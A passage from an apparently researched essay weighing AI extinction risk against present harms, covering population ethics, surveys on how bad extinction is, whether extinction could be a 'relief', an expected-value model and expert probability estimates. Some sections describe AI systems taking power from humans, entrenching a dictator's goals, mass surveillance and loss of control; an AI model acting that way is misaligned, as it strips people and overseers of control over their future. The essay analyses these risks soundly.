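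| Kills everyone instantly and without pain | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, above all for the lost future | Wrong for Benatar, but better afterwards |
| Persuades everyone to have no children | Not bad, if the choice is free and nobody suffers | Still very bad | Good |

The condition about death in the second row matters because the ancient philosopher Epicurus taught that death is not bad for the person who dies. Anyone who agrees with him and holds the equivalence view has trouble explaining what would be wrong with an instant, painless extinction. Most people think death harms its victims by taking away the rest of their lives.

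In the third row, even a free choice could cause suffering, because the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after them. Benatar therefore suggests that people might be justified in having some children during a gradual decline in population, to make the end less miserable.

Hubinger's warning was about an AI that kills people, so all three views give a reason to take it seriously. In practice, they differ on how much more effort people should put into preventing extinction than into preventing a catastrophe with survivors. Anna thinks a disaster that kills everyone is slightly worse than one that kills 99%, while Ben thinks it could be millions of times worse.

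Ben's answer also depends on what replaces us, because Greaves and MacAskill, like Bostrom, count some nonbiological successors as part of humanity. Being replaced by an AI that felt nothing and cared about nothing would not comfort anyone who wants humanity's future to contain happiness, science or justice.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about the 99% war. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this in studies with a total of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford.

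In the British study, Schubert and his co-authors randomly divided 1,251 people into five groups. A control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between 0% and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. People who chose the second difference judged extinction to be *uniquely bad*.

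The other groups answered the same questions with one change:

- *Zebras.* The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- *Sterility.* It leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody.
- *Reminder.* The text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction.
- *Very good future.* If humanity survives, it goes on for a very long time without war, crime or depression, and people are much happier than today.

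The researchers repeated all five versions with Americans and two of them with Oxford students. These are the shares who judged extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

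Parfit's prediction was right. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims, and that most of the possible victims already die when 80% of humanity does. When the victims are zebras, or when humans become sterile but nobody dies, people focus less on the immediate harm and more on the end of the species. The effect of sterility was weaker in the United States, where it could have been due to chance.

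The reminder raised the British figure from 23% to 50%, although it contained nothing participants couldn't have worked out for themselves. The promise of a very good future added another 27 points, as we would expect if people judge a loss by the value of what is lost. In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51, which is strong for a survey).

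But along with the promise, participants in that group read that extinction would mean losing "all of human knowledge and culture" forever, a sentence the control group never saw. Some of the increase may come from that reminder, and some from a description so rosy that it steered participants toward one answer.

The 23% also understates how many people see a further loss in extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the two catastrophes compare like this:

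- The 80% catastrophe kills 6.56 billion people.
- Extinction kills another 1.64 billion.
- The gap between those two numbers is 4.92 billion deaths.

People will judge extinction uniquely bad only if they think losing humanity's future is worse than 4.92 billion deaths. Someone who thinks that loss is as bad as a billion deaths holds a further-loss view, but gives the same answer as Narveson.

Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, and who had presumably thought about the question before. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad in the control version, and 95% did in the version with the very good future. Members of the public were also more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad if they did better on a short test of whether people check their first, intuitive answer. The researchers suggest that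 careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's answer. It may, but people who do well on the test could differ from others in many other ways, and a study that compares them can't separate those differences from the effects of reflection.

In a blog post about the research, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concluded that laypeople's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable".

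### Bad, likely, and still not the top priority

The two-question design leaves out how likely people think extinction is, and what they would give up to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, February 2026) covers both in five studies, four in the United States and one in China. Participants answered between July 2022 and March 2024, long before Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate.

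Three of the studies asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither:

| | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

About a quarter of people called the end of humanity neither good nor bad, which is striking because most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People tended to think painless extinction was less bad than painful extinction, but still bad. So the public seems to combine Anna's reasons with Ben's.

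The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Yet the median American in the 2022 study said that preventing extinction should become the highest priority of governments and society only if the chance reached 30%. The Chinese figure was 40%.

When Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Hopelessness doesn't explain the low ranking, since 92% said in 2022 that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median participant wanted 11% of world income to go towards reducing it, and guessed that the current share was 2%.

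These answers don't fit together well. In the same 2022 study, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% said this would require a probability of extinction higher than their own estimate. Those shares add up to 134%, so at least a third of the participants gave both answers. Many people probably agree that extinction matters enormously when a survey mentions nothing else, but think of other needs, such as hospitals, when the survey brings them up. But in 2019 research by Schubert and colleagues, Americans rated work against extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and healthcare.

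Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This was meant to make the far larger stakes of extinction obvious. When asked the same question about extinction, this group gave a median answer of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the group that had not considered the city. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they divided limited resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare and education.

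In another experiment, with 568 Americans, half took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes in expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. More than 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method in the rest of the survey:

| Median or average answer | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
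| Chance of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Chance needed for top priority | 22% | 20% |
| Priority, from −3 (other issues) to +3 (extinction) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The lesson left priorities unchanged and lowered people's estimates of the danger, so more of them than before thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that priorities may have stayed the same because participants didn't know how to apply the method to extinction, were already reasoning in roughly this way, or had fixed priorities that such calculations don't affect. The estimates may have fallen because people who had just practised on unlikely disasters thought of smaller numbers.

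People's priorities may not be entirely fixed. In the experiment about the city, the group that skipped the city question leaned towards extinction prevention, averaging +0.54 on the same scale. Two months later, the group that had no lesson leaned the other way, averaging −0.68. Everyone in the city experiment had just been asked to imagine a risk that would certainly kill the whole world if it happened, which may have made extinction seem more pressing. Neither intervention changed priorities within its own experiment, but the order and wording of the questions may have affected them considerably.

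People who put healthcare first aren't necessarily miscalculating. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may think the risk can be reduced in principle while doubting that anyone knows how. The extra weight people give to those alive now could also explain much of the ranking, but the study didn't examine it closely.

### What opinion can settle

Surveys can test philosophers' claims about what people believe, such as Benatar's claim that people widely accept his asymmetry until they see where it leads. Across nine experiments with 5,776 people, Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They cite a study by the economist Dean Spears in which only 15% of participants thought that a future child's suffering was morally relevant to a couple's decision but the child's happiness was not. Narveson's neutrality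 is therefore not common sense, though it seems natural to many philosophers.

Benatar replies that someone can think it good to create a happy person without thinking it a duty, and that some of the common beliefs he lists are about duties. He also gives little weight to the opinions of people who haven't studied the matter, and says that almost all philosophers who write about future people accept the asymmetry of duties.

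He has some reason to be wary of lay opinion. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than everyone else, because this raised average welfare. Hardly anyone would defend that preference on reflection, and participants who were prompted to reflect moved towards judging populations by their total welfare. In the forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers said the project's main aim was descriptive and advised caution about simply accepting lay people's intuitions.

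A majority can be wrong about ethics, as majorities have been about slavery. Whether 23% of people judge extinction uniquely bad, as in the control group, or 77% do, as after reading about a future without war, the result doesn't prove whether unborn people's happiness counts. The rise from 23% to 50% after a simple reminder of the long term is more informative, because it suggests that many people had not considered it before answering. Citing the 23% as the public's settled view, or the 77% as its enlightened one, means favoring one wording of the question over another.

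Public opinion bears more directly on what a democratic government may do. Voters are entitled to a say in how much of their money goes towards preventing extinction, even if they can't explain what would make it bad. It therefore matters who answers the surveys, and Coleman and colleagues relied on online panels, including only 143 people in China. The Oregon Research Institute plans nationally representative surveys for *The End of the World*, its project on public views of extinction, which began in May 2025.

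Schubert and colleagues told some participants that the future would be wonderful and left its quality open for others, but no group read about a terrible future. Their results show that people find extinction worse when it would prevent a wonderful future. They don't show how many people would welcome extinction as an escape from a future much worse than the present, and better samples wouldn't show this unless participants were asked about such a future.

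## Whether extinction could be a relief if societal harms are ignored

If Schubert and his colleagues had told some participants that humanity would survive under a permanent worldwide police state that tortured people, some of those who thought extinction terrible might have changed their minds. The claim that extinction could be a relief is about such a future, which people bring on themselves by ignoring what AI does to society.

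No known author claims that extinction could be a relief if societal harms are ignored. *When has the world ever been net positive*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, comes closest. It lists AI weapon drones and algorithmic surveillance among the world's newer cruelties, and suggests that if life contains more misery than joy, extinction "can start to look like mercy". But the essay is about suffering in general, including that of wild animals, and doesn't attribute the misery to neglected societal harms. It also argues against its suggestion, on the grounds that nobody knows which moral theory is true and extinction would be irreversible.

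Others make only part of the claim. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours calls life under a permanent totalitarian regime "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", but it aims to prevent such a regime. A reader commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) wondered whether the suffering in an extinction would at least be short, unlike the suffering under an extreme concentration of power.

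### Three readings

Someone who says "extinction would be a relief" may only mean that people should stop ignoring the harm AI does now. That complaint is justified if present harms get too little attention, regardless of whether extinction would be good or bad.

The claim could instead be about how people would feel. Extinction would leave nobody to feel relieved, and if a few people outlived a tyranny, they might be glad to be rid of it, but humanity would not be extinct. Someone could still feel relief beforehand at the prospect of extinction. The political philosopher Chris Bertram describes something similar in *Into the darkness?* (2026). He fears that AI will bring endless tyranny even if humanity survives. The thought that he probably won't see the worst sometimes lifts his pessimism, until he remembers that his children and grandchildren will have to live under it. His relief is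 about missing that future himself, and he doesn't suggest that his family would be better off dead.

On the third reading, the claim is that a world in which humanity has ended would be better than one in which it continues in misery. This could be true without anyone feeling relief. If a government drops its plans for a torture prison, that is good news, even though nobody will ever know who the prisoners would have been. Only this reading bears on how bad extinction would be.

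Even if extinction could be a relief, that would not justify harming anyone. One outcome can be better than another without anyone having the right to bring it about, and killing people to spare them a bad future would wrong every one of them.

### The argument

As a claim about outcomes, the argument runs:

1. If people neglect the harm AI does to society, the result will be a bad society that lasts.
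2. Life in that society will be worse than no life.
3. Extinction would end that society.
4. So extinction would be a relief, in the sense of a better outcome than survival.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that nobody could reform the society, since reform would be better than extinction. The other is that the process of going extinct would not be worse than the misery it prevented.

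The argument is hard to deny if "will" is replaced with "could", because a bad enough future is surely possible. But that possibility alone doesn't tell anyone what to do. We also need some idea of how likely such a future is and how bad it would be.

### How a bad society could last

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AI as capable as people radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome) and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains how a small group could gain this much power. Large projects have so far needed many people to cooperate. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with an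 AI workforce could carry out projects of this size without having to persuade anyone that its plans were acceptable.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why past tyrannies all ended or changed. Foreign enemies defeated some, including Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia after four. Resistance at home undermined others. Some liberalised or collapsed when a leader died or stepped down.

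AI could weaken all three of these forces:

- *Foreign enemies.* A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them or force them to obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a global government would have no competitors left to bring it down.
- *Resistance.* People who want to resist have to find one another and make plans, and AI could read their messages as they write them. Bertram thinks that even hiding a victim of the regime would become almost impossible, because an extra person in the basement would change the readings from the building's smart devices.
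- *Succession.* Human supporters can change their minds, but a ruler could build AI supporters that stay loyal. An AI could pursue a dictator's goals long after the dictator's death, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep those goals from changing.

This last possibility is an example of *lock-in*, in which some values or institutions become so entrenched that later generations can't change them. Lock-in can happen even without a tyrant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks what would have happened if people had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with, and might have preserved them, and we presumably have moral blind spots too.

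Hutchinson, who posted on the same forum in May 2026, has a strong intuition that hardly anything we do will predictably affect the very distant future. People have often tried to cause lasting change and failed, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. She accepts that AI might make immortal dictators possible, but notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI should produce a lot of new technology. A reader, Ben Millwood, replied that other outcomes may be permanent too. If settling many planets would protect humanity from extinction, it might protect a bad set of institutions too.

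80,000 Hours makes a rough estimate for the next century. It puts the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible at 25%, the chance that somebody will then try it at 25%, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5%:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

These are guesses, too uncertain to rely on heavily. The psychologist David Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, quotes the same article as giving a chance of about 1 in 30,000, roughly a ninetieth of the current figure. Althaus thought a totalitarian regime was considerably more likely than that to control a sizeable part of humanity's future, though he hadn't thought about it much.

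The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries, falling to 0.1% if that number doesn't decrease and rising to 25% if only one country is left.

Neglect might not be the cause. A country could remove all bias from its hiring software and still fall to a general with an automated army. 80,000 Hours also notes that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, since they could lose out to a rival. That makes people less likely to all stand by. But people can act on their interests only if they understand what is happening, and AI-made propaganda could prevent that. Neglect would matter most for harms that weaken people's ability to notice and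 resist a concentration of power, such as mass surveillance and the decline of independent news. People could also lose control gradually because nobody needs their work, a process called gradual disempowerment.

### When is a life worse than no life?

On 10 September 2026, Sebastian Benthall, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what "similarly bad outcomes" could mean. He found the phrase grimly funny because it is hard to think of anything as bad as extinction. The claim that extinction could be a relief requires an outcome that is even worse.

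Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds, and each gives its own account of a life that is worse than none:

- *Hedonism:* the life contains more suffering than happiness.
- *Desire theories:* the life goes against what the person wants, so thoroughly that they would, on informed reflection, prefer not to have it.
- *Objective list theories:* the life lacks things such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, and is full of things such as pain and humiliation, whatever the person thinks of it.

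All three set the bar very low. A life can be unjust, lonely and much worse than it should have been, and still be well above it. Unemployment, one of the main societal harms that people fear from AI, probably wouldn't bring a life anywhere near the bar on its own. Losing a job can make someone miserable for years, but people without jobs still love their families and enjoy music, and in a country made rich by AI they might have plenty to live on. The poorest people in an unequal society can have good lives if they have enough. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, which isn't enough, but hardly anyone would say that it would be better if they had never been born.

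Surveillance takes away freedom, which matters a great deal on an objective list. But Bertram observes that most people already give up privacy happily in exchange for better recommendations. He thinks this is a loss even if they don't mind, and he may well be right, but it doesn't make their lives worthless. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so if living in an unfree society were enough to make extinction a relief, it would already be a relief for most of humanity.

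People under far worse conditions also mostly try to stay alive. They flee from wars, queue for bread and hide from the police. Harriet Jacobs, who was born into slavery in North Carolina, wrote in her 1861 autobiography that death was better than slavery. She had sometimes prayed for her baby son to die, but when he fell dangerously ill, she prayed even harder for him to live. She later hid for nearly seven years in a crawl space under her grandmother's roof before escaping to the North.

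This is evidence that lives in terrible conditions can be worth living, but it isn't conclusive. People may cling to life because they fear death or because their children need them. Those who despaired are also less likely to have left memoirs. And Jacobs could hope to escape, but people under a permanent worldwide tyranny could not.

Outsiders are also poor judges of how good a life is. Surveys have repeatedly found that disabled people rate their own lives more highly than others expect. A person's own judgement deserves far more respect, but despair can pass, often with help, so even that judgement at one moment doesn't settle the value of a whole life. All this counts against declaring a future society's lives worthless based on how they look to us now.

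Some futures would be bad enough, though. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population. If a regime like that ruled the world for a thousand years and kept most people in terror and pain, many of the lives it produced could be worse than no life at all under all three theories. *Suffering risks* are the chance of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far, and they are the strongest support for the claim's second step.

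The victims might not be human. Benthall reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Hinton was warning about what AI might do to us, but the way we treat chickens now is also a warning. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that people in rich and free countries keep tens of billions of animals in conditions that we would call torture if they were inflicted on a human. He fears that people will one day treat conscious AI systems in the same way.

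One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, put the chance of creating AI that can suffer at only about one in a million, but warned that if we did create it, we might instantly cause far more suffering than all the factory farms in history. So a future could be pleasant for almost every human and still contain more misery than joy. People who care about such suffering have a reason to doubt the value of survival. Stopping unemployment or wage theft would not remove that reason, because it comes from the harm humans do to other beings.

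A future can fall far short of the best one possible and still be good. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that more expected value is lost through moral errors than through extinction. One of his examples is a civilisation that fails to create as many happy people as it could, but its inhabitants could still be delighted with their future. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, expects that in most cases where AI takes power from humans, people will "feel pretty fine with it". Critics may call such a future a tragedy, but it isn't necessarily worse than extinction.

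### Would extinction end the misery?

The third step of the argument, that extinction would end the bad society, may be false with AI. Human suffering would end, but a dictator's AI could keep running the regime with no people left in it. If digital minds are the ones suffering, as in the future that Bentham's Bulldog fears, human extinction might change nothing for them, or might even remove the only beings who could have freed them. Wild animals would also go on starving and being eaten, with nobody left who might one day find a way to help.

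MacAskill argues more generally that an AI takeover would determine who guides the future, since a civilisation of AI systems would continue and spread through space in essentially every such case. He adds that if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve in the Earth's remaining time. He estimates a less than 1% chance that anything before 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. Someone who welcomed human extinction because it would end cruelty could therefore be wrong, since our successors might be either kinder or crueller than we are.

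Reform is a better end to oppression than extinction, when reform is possible. A Cambodian in 1977 had little reason for hope, but the Khmer Rouge lost power in January 1979, and the country's population has more than doubled since then. The value of a late recovery depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a tyranny oppresses the world for 80 years and is followed by 800 decent years. The bad years would have to be more than ten times as bad as the decent ones are good for the whole period to be worse than nothing. But nobody can know in advance that a tyranny will fall, and AI might make the next one much harder to remove.

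### The calculation

A small model shows how much the claim demands. Suppose that humanity either goes extinct or survives, and that survival leads to one of two futures:

- With probability 1 − *q*, the future is good and has the value *g*.
- With probability *q*, the future is worse than nothing and has the value −*b*.

Extinction has the value 0, less the harm *D* of dying. *D* stands for the pain and terror of going extinct and for anything else that makes the deaths bad in themselves. It doesn't include the good years that people lose, because *g* already counts them. The expected values are then:

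- Survival: (1 − *q*)*g* − *qb*
- Extinction: −*D*

If we leave *D* aside, extinction is better only if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*g*, or equivalently, *q* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *b*). If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, the bad one has to be more likely than not. If it is ten times as bad, a chance of more than 1 in 11 is enough.

We can also turn the question round, and ask how bad the bad future would have to be for a given probability:

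| Chance of the bad future | Extinction is better only if *b* is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × *g* |
| 25% (Caplan, if only one country is left) | 3 × *g* |
| 9.1%, or 1 in 11 | 10 × *g* |
| 5% (Caplan) | 19 × *g* |
| 0.3% (80,000 Hours) | about 330 × *g* |
| 1 in 30,000 (the figure Althaus quotes) | about 30,000 × *g* |

The estimates cover different periods and only totalitarian rule. Including other terrible futures, such as one with vast numbers of suffering digital minds, would raise *q*. But some totalitarian regimes would leave most people with lives worth living, so they don't belong in *q*.

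Including *D* makes the claim harder to defend, because extinction is then better only if *q* is greater than (*g* + *D*) ÷ (*g* + *b*). Suppose *b* equals *g*, and *D* is half as large. The bad future must then be more than 75% likely, rather than more than 50%, for extinction to be better. If *D* is at least as large as *b*, extinction is never better, even when the bad future is certain. Someone who counts trillions of future lives will think *D* is tiny compared with *g* and *b*, but someone who cares mainly about people alive now will think it is large.

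Much of the dispute is about *b*. As the forum essay observes, joy and suffering have no shared unit, so we can't measure whether a century of tyranny is as bad as a century of freedom is good, or ten times as bad. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. For them *b* is effectively infinite, and any chance, however small, of a future with such suffering makes extinction better. But people are being tortured today, so anyone who holds this view should think that extinction would already be an improvement, whether or not societal harms are ignored.

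### Why a better future makes survival worth more

The model treats *q* as fixed, but people can change it. Let *g* and *b* both be 100, leave *D* aside, and suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction. The table gives the expected value of the future before and after each of two improvements:

| | 40% chance that survival is bad | 30% chance that survival is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction | 18 | 36 |
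| No chance of extinction | 20 | 40 |

Preventing extinction and improving the future each make the other more valuable. Removing a 10% risk of extinction gains 2 points if the chance of a bad future is 40%, and 4 points if it is 30%, because survival is worth more when the future is likely to be better. Cutting the chance of a bad future from 40% to 30% gains 18 points if the 10% extinction risk remains and 20 if it is gone, because people benefit from a better society only if they survive to see it.

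If the chance of a bad future is 60%, survival is worth −20 and extinction scores higher in the model. This is the strongest case for calling extinction a relief, but it compares only two options. If people can reduce the chance of a bad future to 40%, survival is worth +20, which is better than either. Extinction comes out best only if nobody can bring that chance below 50%, and nobody in 2026 knows enough about the coming centuries to be sure of that.

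The two aims can conflict when a single measure affects both risks. Caplan fears that governments will respond to threats such as AI with worldwide surveillance that a tyrant could later take over. Suppose a treaty removed the whole 10% risk of extinction but raised the chance of a bad future from 40% to 45%. The expected value would fall from 18 to 10, so the treaty would do more harm than good. If the chance rose by only half a percentage point, the expected value would be 19, and the treaty would be barely worth having. Anyone who designs a system to monitor dangerous AI should therefore put as much work into who controls the system as into the monitoring itself.

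Other measures avoid the conflict. Hutchinson mentions a pause in AI development and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, who could reveal an unsafe model or a secret plan to take power.

### What does and doesn't follow

The claim is right that survival isn't enough. A future can be worse than extinction, and someone who works only to keep humanity alive could help bring about a disaster. Many longtermists now agree. Hutchinson reports that they have shifted their attention from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power, though she isn't sure all their reasons are good.

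A permanent society in which life is worse than death is itself an existential catastrophe, so anyone who fears it is worried about the long-term future, just as people who fear extinction are. The claim that extinction could be a relief therefore doesn't support putting present harms first. Present harms count in this argument only if they help to bring that society about.

It also doesn't follow that anyone may let extinction happen. The forum essay rejects killing people but asks whether not intervening to prevent extinction might be the least harmful course, though it admits that doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a government learned that a deadly new virus was spreading and withheld a vaccine because it expected the next century to be miserable. It would be letting people die based on a forecast that might be wrong, even though most of them want to live and none had agreed to it.

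## How much weight an uncertain probability can bear

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe could be as wrong as that government's forecast of a miserable century. Nobody can check how often AI wipes out the species that builds it, so the probability of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Comparing that danger with present harms means weighing this judgement against measurements anyone can check, such as how long Trevis Williams spent in jail.

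### Who gives the numbers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median was 5%.

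The question has no deadline and covers futures in which people survive, so the median answer of 10% is not the chance that AI kills everyone. The answers also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The very high answers pull the mean up to 18.3%. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, not the median, in an expected-value calculation.

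Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts emailed replied, and the group thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. AI Impacts asks the extinction question in several ways, and its *FAQ* reports similar answers to all of them. But wording matters a great deal for questions about timing. One group of respondents, asked when machines would beat people at every task, gave even odds of it happening by 2042. Another group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave even odds by 2098. In the 2023 round the gap was even wider, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If a change of wording can move the expected date by half a century, researchers' views about where AI is heading probably aren't very settled.

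Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. People who go to an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one that large occurred.

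The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an older exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Their record deserves respect, but it comes from questions that were answered within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

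*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10%. But they counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, so we can infer very little about extinction from their estimates.

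Individuals tend to give the highest estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two well above Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers don't add an independent opinion, because the models learned from text in which people discuss earlier estimates.

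| Whose estimate | What it covers | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No deadline | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
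| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | No deadline | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same as the AI researchers | No deadline | 10% (median) |

Five of the seven rows give a figure of 10%, but for four different events, so the agreement is mostly a coincidence of round numbers.

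### Calling them guesses

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote in his newsletter Big Technology in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable". He thinks the percentages are guesses about what might happen after years of development, and that the percent sign only makes them look like mathematics. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which she thinks lends authority to a wild claim. She also shortens his ten years to 2030, which shows how easily people drop the conditions attached to these figures. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

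The sceptics are right about how people arrive at these numbers. Nobody has repeated trials to count, as Müller and Spielkamp also object.

People who fear extinction also have no agreed account of how it would happen. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". The article also cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which concluded that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Coxon has admitted that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. The lack of a specific scenario is weaker evidence against the risk than it may seem, because a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But the comparison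 assumes that AI will be that much better than people at gaining power, which is part of the dispute.

But a minister who considers the risk unquantifiable still has to decide whether to fund AI safety. If she doesn't fund it, she acts as though the danger were small or the work useless. Describing the risk in words doesn't help her much either. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader might take that to mean 1% and another 30%, without either realizing that they disagreed.

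Rough estimates can also be accurate. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The philosopher Huw Price uses the case to show that risk managers often have to rely on expert judgement instead of large trials. Shuttles were lost on two of the programme's 135 flights, so the engineers' figure was close. But those engineers had built and tested the shuttle's parts, while people estimating the risk from superintelligence have no such experience because nobody has built one.

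None of this shows that 10% is the right figure, and defensible estimates vary enough to change decisions. In Jones's economic model, a 1% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year, while a 0.1% risk justifies spending nothing. One of Hanania's readers argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same response. Both risks seem high enough to justify acting, but they don't seem to justify giving up the same amount.

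Some optimists may expect AI to do little harm because they expect governments to restrain it. If so, their low estimates assume restraint and are not a reason to forgo it.

### Price's low bar

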